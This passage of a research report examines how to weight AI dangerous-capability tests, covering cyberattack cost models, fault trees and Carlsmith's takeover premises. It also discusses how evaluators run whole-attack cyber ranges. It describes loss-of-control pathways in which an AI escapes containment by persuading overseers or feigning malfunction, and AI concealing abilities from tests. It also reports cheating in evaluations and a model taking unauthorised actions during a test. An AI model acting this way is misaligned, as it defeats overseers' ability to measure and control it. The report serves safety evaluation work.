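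The cost estimates guide the choice of skills to test, but not the weight of each challenge. In the headline result, each of the 12 hard challenges has a weight of one twelfth, whether it tests an expensive phase or one that barely qualifies as a bottleneck. The 38 easier challenges have no weight.

### What a cost saving is worth

Suppose an attack costs 100 units, of which preparation takes 60, getting in takes 30 and stealing the data takes 10. Halving the cost of preparation saves 30 units, while removing the cost of the theft altogether saves only 10. In general:

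cost saved = sum over phases of (baseline cost of the phase × fraction of that cost saved by AI)

Each phase's weight is therefore its share of the cost, here 60%, 30% and 10%. The savings are additive, so the analyst has no joint effect to divide among the phases.

In a chain of probabilities, by contrast, every required step has an elasticity of 1, so equal proportional gains should get equal weight, regardless of what each step costs.

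The choice between these models depends largely on whether attackers can try again after a failure. If preparation takes six tries on average, at 10 units each, it costs an average of 60 units. AI that doubles the chance of success per try cuts the average to three tries and saves 30 units. Failure here only costs money, so cost shares are the right weights. But if a failed attempt to get in alerts the victim and ends the attack, the attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A real attack can easily contain both kinds of step, and a tester who uses only one model will then get some of the weights wrong.

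A large criminal group might also work like an assembly line, with separate teams for preparation, entry and theft working on successive attacks. If the phases take 60, 30 and 10 days, the group completes one attack every 60 days, and only faster preparation would let it attack more often.

The table shows how much the number of successful attacks rises if AI doubles performance at one phase. Doubling performance means halving the phase's cost in the first row, doubling its chance of success in the second and halving its duration in the third.

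| Model | Preparation | Entry | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs add up and attackers spend a fixed total | +43% | +18% | +5% |
| Probabilities multiply | +100% | +100% | +100% |
| Separate teams work in parallel | +100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row depends on an assumption about behaviour. Expected loss rises only if attackers respond to lower costs by launching more attacks, or by spending the savings on better ones. The row assumes that they keep spending the same total, so the number of attacks rises in inverse proportion to the cost. A more general version is:

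new number of attempts = old number × (old cost ÷ new cost)^r

Here r measures how strongly attackers respond to cost. Suppose an attack causes an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and AI halves the cost of preparation, which lowers the total cost from 100 units to 70. The expected loss stays the same if r is 0, rises by about $430 million if r is 1, and rises by just over $1 billion if r is 2. The cost survey provides no estimate of r. In SaferAI's cyber study, experts doubted that attacks would become more frequent, which suggests a low r for established criminal groups.

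Newcomers may respond abruptly to falling costs. Suppose a group has 65 units to spend. If AI only halves the cost of preparation, the attack costs 70, and if AI only makes the theft free, it costs 90. The group can't afford either, but if AI does both, the cost falls to 60 and the group can attack. The Shapley value then gives each improvement half the credit, although the first saves three times as much as the second. If the group had 75 units, the improvement in preparation would be enough by itself and would get all the credit. The resulting losses are often not additive, even if the costs are.

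Google DeepMind leaves this last part of the reasoning to cybersecurity experts, who review the test results and decide whether a model has reached the critical level. That is reasonable given how little anyone knows about r, but two groups of experts could draw different conclusions from the same cost saving.

### An attack without a narrow technical bottleneck

A bottleneck is easiest to test when it is one fairly narrow skill. This does not seem to be the case for the attack described in Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also published the bioterrorism and worm models. The paper examines a cyberattack that causes $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, which is about 10,000 times more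 disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

Van der Merwe analysed two routes to such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade of failures and then keep the power from coming back. The main constraint on both appears to be operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither route has a single narrow technical bottleneck.

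For worms, Halstead and Righetti found broad agreement that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other tasks, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. A likely reason for the contrast with grid attacks is that a worm spreads by itself, so its makers can reach many victims with one exploit, while grid attackers may need to do new work for each target.

Suppose a tool costs 10 units to develop and one unit per target to use. Development accounts for 91% of the cost of attacking one target but only 9% of the cost of attacking 100. A test of tool development would deserve most of the weight in the first case and very little in the second.

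Large operations also require reliability. If attackers have to succeed independently at each of 50 targets, the whole attack has a 0.5% chance of success when their chance at each target is 90%, and a 61% chance when it is 99%. Real attackers might be able to tolerate some failures, which would reduce the difference, but many tests would not distinguish a 90% success rate from a 99% one. In the Gemini 3 Pro tests, for example, the testers made 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can get the same score as one that succeeds every time.

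Reweighting isolated skill tests cannot solve this problem because none of them measures coordination. A model could pass every test and still be unable to manage a hundred operations at once. The tests could also underestimate risk. A state agency that already has the technical skills might gain most from AI that plans and supervises its operations, even if that AI does badly on technical challenges. Testers therefore need either tests of whole attacks or tasks that measure coordination directly, such as tracking many targets and changing plans when some attempts fail.

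GovAI also doubts that companies should use the $100 billion scenario to trigger costly safeguards specific to it. AI that let less skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict. In the cost model, their r may be close to zero, so even a large saving might add little to the expected loss. Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage appear qualitatively easier, and van der Merwe suggests that they may provide more useful capability thresholds.

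### What happens after AI removes a bottleneck

Even a clear bottleneck may shift. If AI cuts the cost of preparation by 90% in the earlier example, the total falls from 100 units to 46, and getting in becomes the most expensive phase.

| | Preparation | Entry | Theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline cost | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Baseline share | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Cost after AI improves preparation | 6 | 30 | 10 | 46 |
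| New share | 13% | 65% | 22% | 100% |

The baseline shares still measure the total saving correctly. If a later AI system also halves the cost of getting in, it saves another 15 units, as it would have at the start, but that saving now adds many more attacks. Suppose attackers can afford 100 attacks a year at baseline and their total spending stays the same. The 54 units saved on preparation let them launch 117 more attacks a year, and the next 15 units add another 105. A tester who kept the baseline weights would treat the later improvement as less than a third as important as the earlier one, even though it adds almost as many attacks.

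A tester who measured only preparation would miss the later improvement. Even if preparation were free, the attack would still cost 40 units, so help with that phase alone can cut the total cost by a factor of 2.5 at most. The worm model has a similar limit because few of the professionals who gain the ability to develop an elite exploit can do the remaining work.

On the assembly line, the change is more sudden. Once AI has cut preparation to 30 days, preparation and entry take equally long, and speeding up only one of them does not increase the number of attacks. A tester who examined one phase at a time would conclude that no phase mattered, although speeding up both would lead to more attacks.

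Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update the attacks, the bottleneck analysis and the tests as AI improves. Google DeepMind's newer challenges are one such update, since Gemini 3 Pro had almost reached the maximum score on the older hard ones. The cost survey would also have to change, because it covered the cost of attacks without AI. Repeating it unchanged would tend to identify the same bottlenecks even after AI had removed them. To find the new bottlenecks, experts would have to estimate costs for attackers who already use the best available AI, or testers could observe where AI systems get stuck in simulated networks.

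New weights also make scores from different years hard to compare. A model's score could fall because testers moved weight to a phase where the model is weak, even though it is as dangerous as before. Testers can avoid this by keeping the results for each task and recalculating old models' scores with the new weights. This only works if they tested the old models on the phases that later became bottlenecks, so they have a reason to run at least a few tests of entry while preparation is still the main obstacle.

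## Weights from maps of the whole system, including loss of control

SaferAI, Google DeepMind and GovAI each modelled a few chosen attacks, so any capability that matters only on other pathways to harm gets no weight. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues therefore want assessors to start with the AI system and look for everything about it that could lead to harm. They accept that this leaves less time for each pathway, but argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

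### Searching the whole space of hazards

The framework adapts the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study* and its successors. Wisakanto and colleagues sort a system's features, which they call aspects, into four categories:

- capabilities, meaning what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act
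- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature where the harm would occur

Each category branches through four further levels, down to individual hazards. The listed hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add others that fit the system.

Assessors raise one aspect at a time to the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis, but it is closer to risk achievement worth, which measures how much worse things would get if one input reached its maximum. It does not identify the step that limits attackers most.

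Assessors also consider both competence and incompetence, because an AI system can cause harm by succeeding at something nobody wants or by failing at something people rely on. The two can combine. A system that plans well but misunderstands safety rules may carry out an unsafe plan competently. This complicates weighting, because a low score on following safety rules adds to the risk. A tester who includes tasks on following safety rules has to count failures on them or give them negative weights.

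Deeper versions of the assessment also examine pairs of aspects. A system with 30 aspects has 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend relying on catalogues of known and imagined threats for the larger combinations.

The assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Working forward, they might start with strong reasoning ability, follow it to the exploitation of a software flaw, and end at a failure of critical infrastructure. Working backward, they might start with mass manipulation, conclude that it requires a detailed understanding of human psychology, and trace that understanding to reasoning ability and knowledge of human behaviour. Backward tracing is especially useful to testers because it can reveal a required capability that no existing task measures.

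### What weights a banded report can support

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose bands for severity and likelihood instead of estimating exact probabilities. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to anything less likely than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors can use test results when they choose a band. For example, a safety filter's 30% failure rate against attempts to bypass it is partial evidence for one step of a misuse pathway.

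These bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too wide for precise weights. The top likelihood band runs from odds of 1:10 (a probability of about 9%) to 1:1 (50%), so two pathways in it could differ in probability by a factor of 5.5. If they were equally severe, the correct weights could be anywhere from 50% each to 85% and 15%. If the severity band also spanned a factor of ten, the split could be as uneven as 98% to 2%.

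The risk levels are not suitable as weights either. If three capabilities have risk levels of 8, 6 and 4, dividing each by the total gives weights of 44%, 33% and 22%. But if each level represented ten times the expected loss of the one below, the weights should be about 99%, 1% and 0.01%.

Another problem is that the report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that minor scenarios would not dilute a severe one. That makes sense for a warning, but a group with ten severe pathways gets the same rating as a group with one, even though the expected loss may be ten times as large. Teams that still disagree after discussion also keep the highest estimate, which tends to give more weight to the hazards people disagree about most.

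A tester could add up rough expected losses from the full log of scenarios. However, the categories overlap on purpose, so a pathway that needs reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access might appear under all three, and adding the categories together would then count its loss three times. The tester would have to list each pathway once and then divide its loss among the categories, for example with the Shapley value.

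Wisakanto and colleagues say the results can show which parts of a pathway contribute most to the risk, but they propose the framework for choosing safeguards and comparing systems, not for weighting test tasks. For weighting, it is probably most useful as a check. A capability with a high risk level but no tasks in the test has a weight of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. A small weight is defensible for a capability that has the lowest risk level under every assessor's assumptions.

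### A network that includes the defences

An analyst can also cover the whole system by putting all the causes into one diagram. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to decide when cyber risk has become intolerable. They argue that companies' thresholds rely on yes-or-no limits and vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". They say a network would let evaluators estimate the probability of crossing a threshold and revise it as evidence arrives.

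Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold concerns AI that changes how attackers work, either faster than defenders can respond or so abruptly that the whole threat changes. They break this threshold into smaller variables and sketch a network for phishing (sending deceptive messages to get information or access). Its nodes include the AI system's command of language on the attackers' side and email filtering on the defenders' side. Arrows lead from these nodes to the outcome, whether an employee opens a malicious email. The node for the growth in phishing due to AI has four possible states.

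Including defences in the network can change the weights greatly. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-personalised phishing messages, the same rate as for human experts' messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI system detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If an attack succeeds when a message gets past such a filter and the recipient then clicks, its chance of success is 54% × 2.75%, or about 1.5%, far below the 12% for ordinary phishing with no filter.

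The Birnbaum importance of persuasion is then 0.0275, the chance that a message gets through, and the importance of evading the filter is 0.54. One extra percentage point on evasion adds about 20 times as much risk as one on persuasion. A tester who left out the filter would have given persuasion all the weight. The calculation assumes that every target uses the filter and that the filter catches persuasive messages as often as clumsy ones. Adding an arrow to the map from writing quality to the filter's success rate would remove the second assumption.

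Jackson and colleagues want to use such a network to identify which AI capability would pose the greatest threat of breaching a threshold if it advanced unexpectedly. The answer would be close to a set of capability weights. They do not give an answer, because the phishing network is an illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning test results into the probabilities the network needs.

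The probability tables grow exponentially with the number of causes, which is a serious obstacle. If the node for phishing growth had five causes with four states each, it alone would need 3,072 estimates, three for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes. An analyst can reduce the number by assuming a simple formula for how the causes combine, but the formula then partly determines the weights.

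The network also cannot contain feedback loops. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues mention giving each variable a separate node for each period, so that this month's attacks can affect next month's filters without creating a loop. But this multiplies the number of estimates, so they suggest that it may be better to keep the model static and replace it often.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

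Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so analysts have no past cases to study, as they do with cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses and possible early signs are poorly documented. The first models therefore came from arguments about what would have to be true for a catastrophe to occur.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, turned the arguments of that time into a fault tree. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans. This event requires six conditions, grouped in two branches.

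| The AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity | The AI uses that advantage unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People build a seed AI | It does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely |

The tree breaks several conditions down further. People might build a seed AI with human-level ability in every field, or one that is worse than humans at most things but very good at programming and AI research. They might also copy a human brain, which would require scanning it, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the result. Barrett and Baum add possible safeguards, such as review boards for risky research, and draw arrows from each one to the conditions it might affect.

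They assign no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. The weights can therefore come only from structural importance, which gives the six required conditions equal weight. A test couldn't measure some of these conditions, such as whether superintelligence is possible.

The lower levels of the tree do suggest capabilities to test. Skill at programming and AI research matters because it could start the self-improvement. Skill at persuading the people in charge of containment, or at pretending to malfunction, could help the system escape. Barrett and Baum say their model can help people decide which early events to monitor, but they don't say how much each capability should count.

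Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some parts of the tree connect. For example, a catastrophe might require the failure of both the safety measures built into the seed AI and the measures taken while it improves itself, or either failure might be enough. They label this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each version.

Suppose the built-in measures fail 20% of the time and the later ones 50%, independently. With an AND gate, safety fails 10% of the time, and weights based on Birnbaum importance are 71% for the built-in measures and 29% for the later ones. With an OR gate, safety fails 60% of the time, and the weights are 38% and 62%. The choice of gate therefore reverses the ranking, even though the measures' failure rates stay the same. If the analyst considers both gates equally likely, the weights are 50% each.

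The containment branch is ambiguous in this way. In the text, Barrett and Baum first say that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then restate this as a case in which the AI becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it, which requires both failures.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that give people power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He estimated the probability that each of the argument's six premises would be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were. The last column divides the total risk by each premise's probability, to show what the risk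 would be if that premise were certain.

| Premise | Probability | Total risk if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
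| 5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Premises 3 and 5 have the most room to increase the risk, but they need very different tests. Premise 5 depends mainly on what AI systems can do against human resistance, so tests of hacking, manipulation and long-term planning would get weight. Premise 3 depends on how hard it is to give a system safe goals, so the relevant tests would examine what a system tries to do when it has the chance. A tester who measured only capabilities would miss premise 3. Carlsmith used the probabilities to estimate the risk and did not convert them into test weights.

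An interactive software model from 2023 builds on this chain. Users can enter their own probabilities, combine estimates from several experts, and represent both uncertainty about the outcome and disagreement among the experts. Experts in this field can disagree so much that one puts a premise at 15% and another at 80%. If two experts gave those probabilities for premise 3 and accepted Carlsmith's other figures, they would put the total risk at 1.9% and 10.3% respectively. Making premise 3 certain would multiply the first expert's risk by 6.7 but the second's by only 1.25, so they would also disagree about how much attention the premise deserves.

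Users can also combine the model's result with an "outside view", meaning evidence from outside the argument, such as how often abstract predictions like this are wrong. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted the outside view to count as much as the chain of premises. If the outside view put the risk near zero, counting the two equally would halve the total to 2.6%. It would also halve the effect of every premise, so the weights would not change.

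Workshop participants also thought that $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural stage for some kinds of takeover. An AI system might gain resources legally, or use manipulation and economic pressure, and cause little visible damage before it was too late to respond. Such a takeover does not fit premise 4, so weights based on the chain would probably be too low for manipulation.

They also wanted to replace "advanced capabilities" with skills that testers can measure, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda, but they disagreed about which mattered most. Ranking abilities is difficult partly because the order in which they appear could matter. If AI systems came to understand their situation before they could plan well, they might try to manipulate people clumsily and get caught. Those failures could serve as warnings and reduce the total risk. Gaining the same ability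 could therefore lower the risk at one time and raise it later.

### Does a long list of premises make the risk look too small?

A common objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that almost any event looks unlikely once somebody lists enough conditions for it. Part of the concern is that the conditions can depend on each other. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that safe AI is very hard to build and a 30% chance that power-seeking AI causes enormous damage. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of both. But the damage might be much more likely if safe AI is very hard to build. If its probability in that case is 70%, the chance of both is 28%.

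Carlsmith's method already accounts for this part of the objection. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, as with the steps in SaferAI's attack models, so multiplying the probabilities is correct however strongly the premises depend on each other.

The method requires people to vividly imagine that the earlier premises are true, which is hard by the fourth or fifth premise. Workshop participants pointed out that premise 3 could be true in a world where some developers had nonetheless built safe AI and were using it for defence. It could also be true in a world that had already responded to several frightening incidents, or in one where the first dangerous system appeared without warning. To estimate premise 4, an expert has to average over all these worlds, weighted by how likely each is.

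People may also avoid very high probabilities. If eight premises each have a 98% chance given the earlier ones, all eight are true 85% of the time. An estimator who caps each premise at 85% would get 27%. Conditional estimates do not correct this habit. The habit also distorts the weights, because making a premise certain appears to raise the risk by 18% when the true figure is 2%.

The same mistake can make the risk look too large if the analyst lists everything that has to go right for humanity to survive. The workshop participants thought that Carlsmith's chain was biased towards optimism, but that simply reversing it would introduce the opposite bias. A tester can check whether the same capabilities rank highest in both versions.

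### What has replaced the early models

Barrett and Baum's tree and Carlsmith's chain are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1, for example, predates AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If premises 1 and 2 are now certain and the other figures stay the same, Carlsmith's total rises to 9.9%, but the relative importance of premises 3 to 6 does not change.

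Newer work has extended the general methods to loss of control but has not produced an agreed list of steps. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues noted that loss of control still had no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue from which SaferAI took its attack steps. Without one, two groups could divide the same pathway into different steps and reach different weights before estimating anything. Using AI systems as simulated experts is also harder to justify for loss of control than for ransomware. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular, because the systems giving the estimates have the same kind of design as the systems being assessed. They also warn that more capable systems might give strategically biased answers.

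Wisakanto and colleagues' framework covers hazards such as deception and loss of control. Assessors can give a pathway to harm a very low likelihood if tests show that the AI system lacks an ability the pathway requires. The test result then limits the pathway's likelihood instead of adding to a weighted score, so strength at one required step can't make up for weakness at another. But they warn that failing to demonstrate an ability does not prove that the system lacks it, and that a system might learn to conceal what it can do.

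Suppose the assessors think there is a 20% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, and a test then fails to find it. If the test misses the ability 10% of the time when it is present, the chance that the system has it falls to 2.4%. If the system is good at hiding its abilities and the test misses them 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 13%. A test of concealment can therefore matter even if concealment is not a step in the pathway, because its result affects how far the assessors can trust low scores on other tests.

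## The case for testing whole attacks instead of weighting steps

A tester could avoid weighting steps by putting an AI system in a simulated network and seeing whether it completes an attack from start to finish. The system has to complete every step to succeed, so the result reflects all the steps without anyone deciding how much each one counts. How appealing this approach is depends partly on how far weights derived from a risk model can be trusted.

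### Why the weights are hard to trust

Actuaries can compare a flood model's predictions with flood records. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, nobody can check models of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened. Waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Ordinary cyberattacks are better documented, but damage estimates vary greatly between sources, and it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack.

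Poor data matters more because the results are so sensitive to it. In the three-step attack, AI raised the chance of completing step B from 0.1 to 0.3. If the true baseline were 0.2, B would have improved by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, and A's log-scale share of the increase would be 31% instead of 14%. An error of ten percentage points in one baseline would more than double A's weight. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, using step probabilities borrowed from SaferAI. When they varied the chance of spreading to other machines from 50% to 80% and the chance of getting the data out from 70% to 95%, the chance of completing the whole attack ranged from about 5% to about 12%.

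Precise weights can also make guesses look like measurements. A company that reports a risk-weighted score of 63.4% seems to know more than one that reports 12 of 20 tasks solved, even if experts chose the weights in a single afternoon. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more detailed model may give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. The summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* gave the same false impression.

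In an online discussion of SaferAI's proposal, one critic suggested asking experts directly for the annual damage. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. The critic thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. The critic also thought that the model left out some of the most important considerations, such as a rush of new attackers once an attack becomes profitable.

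The researchers accepted that their models are too static but doubted that direct estimates would be better. Experts answering a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so their answers could differ even if they agree about AI. The researchers hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the detailed model. The objection about hidden disagreement is more serious for anyone setting weights, because each step's weight depends largely on how the steps combine.

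### What happened when AI systems attempted whole attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, an AI system has to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results Anterola and colleagues collected.

| AI system | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
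|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last row seems to combine two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI first reported 3 completions in 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version then completed 6 of 10. It was also the first system to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The same post reports three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two.

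Both ranges simulate small, undefended networks, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which AISI (December 2026) describes as having stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11, and failed the twelfth because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

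Tests of separate skills would have given a misleading picture of this progress. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, uses both kinds of test. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved only 20, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, but its average success rate on full-attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between 20 and 22 could easily be due to chance. But no set of positive weights on those 22 results would have put GPT-6 Astra ahead, although it is clearly the better attacker.

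### A trigger that needs no dollar estimates

Anterola and colleagues use The Last Ones to propose a minimum safety threshold for all AI companies. A company would have to add safeguards once its system completed the whole attack even once. To make results comparable, testers would fix in advance the number of attempts, the software around the model and a computing budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

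They prefer this yes-or-no rule to a threshold such as a 5% completion rate because nobody has to defend the choice of 5%. They also regard the first completions as a real change, since no system released before 2026 had managed one. They separately estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks, but write that the trigger's justification "does not depend on the dollar calculation". Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended networks.

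In April 2026, the proposed shared rule would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability under its own policy and introduced safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the range, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues want to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome, but their rule doesn't do so. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, and with the method they chose, the Clopper–Pearson interval, one success is always enough. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower limit of 0.25% at the usual 95% confidence level. Requiring a lower limit above 1% would fix this, because one success in ten would fail and two would pass, with a limit of about 2.5%, but someone would have to justify choosing 1%.

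Failures are also weak evidence when there are so few attempts. A system that can complete the attack 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest system from before 2026 in the table, AISI continued only five runs up to the full budget of 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Real attackers can spend as much as they like, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no completions at the fixed budget may succeed with a larger one.

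### The choices that whole-attack tests still involve

Testing whole attacks still involves weights, because someone has to choose the attacks. An attack that nobody simulates has a weight of zero, just as a missing pathway does in a fault tree. The attacks that are simulated can also differ in how much risk they represent. Suppose a tester has two ranges, one simulating ransomware against a small firm and the other sabotage of a power company. One AI system always completes the ransomware attack and never the sabotage, and another does the reverse. Both have an average completion rate of 50%, and both would set off a trigger that requires only one completed attack. If the ransomware ability adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss and the sabotage ability adds $20 billion, the tester needs a risk model to see that the second system adds more risk.

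The ranges also leave out parts of the attacks they cover. AISI's ranges begin after the attackers have entered the network, so they give no weight to gaining access, one of the steps that AI helped with most in many of SaferAI's scenarios. The ranges also estimate only the probability that an attack succeeds, so they give no weight to any increase AI causes in the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

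A range tests what AI can do alone, but attackers can combine its abilities with their own. Suppose an AI system is certain to complete steps A and B of the three-step attack but can't do C, so it never completes the attack by itself. Attackers who use it for A and B and do C themselves, with their usual 80% chance of success, complete the attack 80% of the time instead of 4%. A trigger based on full completion by the AI alone would miss this twentyfold increase in risk.

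Whole-attack tests may also give little warning. The table shows what would happen in a 32-step attack if every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

If a system succeeded at each step 90% of the time, a tester would have a 29% chance of seeing at least one full completion in ten attempts. At 95% per step, the chance would be 88%. A modest improvement could therefore take a system from apparent failure to regular success. Something like this may have happened with Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never completed and GPT-6 Astra completed in every finished run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI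 had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning, and on The Last Ones it rose from 11 to 16 before any system finished. But using this average means weighting steps again, with each of the 32 steps counting equally. Other graded measures have limits too. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview then far exceeded the trend, so the measure had shown the direction of progress but not how soon these abilities would arrive.

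Testers also have to check how a system passed. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Rehearsals can also have effects outside the simulation. OpenAI describes an AISI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

Testers cannot rehearse some attacks in full. For example, they cannot release a dangerous virus to find out whether AI-assisted attackers would succeed. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that existing tests concentrate on the early ones, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. Two of the later stages, which they consider potentially the most consequential, have no agreed tests for AI's contribution. They conclude that there is too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biological risk. Testers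 can still examine individual stages safely, but they then need a model of how the stages combine.

### How modellers would check weights without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues think researchers can validate parts of a catastrophic risk model, though they do not expect to validate a whole one. In some trials, researchers give novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a challenge. They can then compare the results with the experts' predictions for that step. Whole-attack tests can similarly check how a model combines its steps. If a system succeeds at each of 32 steps 95% of the time when tested on each separately, multiplying the probabilities gives a predicted completion rate of 19%. If the system actually completes the whole attack 60% of the time, multiplying them was a mistake.

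Another proposal is to build several models with different structures and compare the results. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank safeguards A, B and C in the same order of benefit. Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement can matter more for decisions than accurate totals. If the rankings differ, the comparison shows which assumptions need more attention. For example, replacing AND with OR at Barrett and Baum's uncertain gate reversed the ranking of the two safety measures.

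A shared ranking of the steps is enough to decide which tests to write first, but not to calculate a score. Suppose two models both rank step B first, A second and C third, but the weights are 45%, 35% and 20% in the first model and 90%, 9% and 1% in the second. Under the first model, an AI system that can do only B scores 45%, and a system that can do only A and C scores 55%. Under the second model, they score 90% and 10%, so which system is rated more dangerous depends on the model used.

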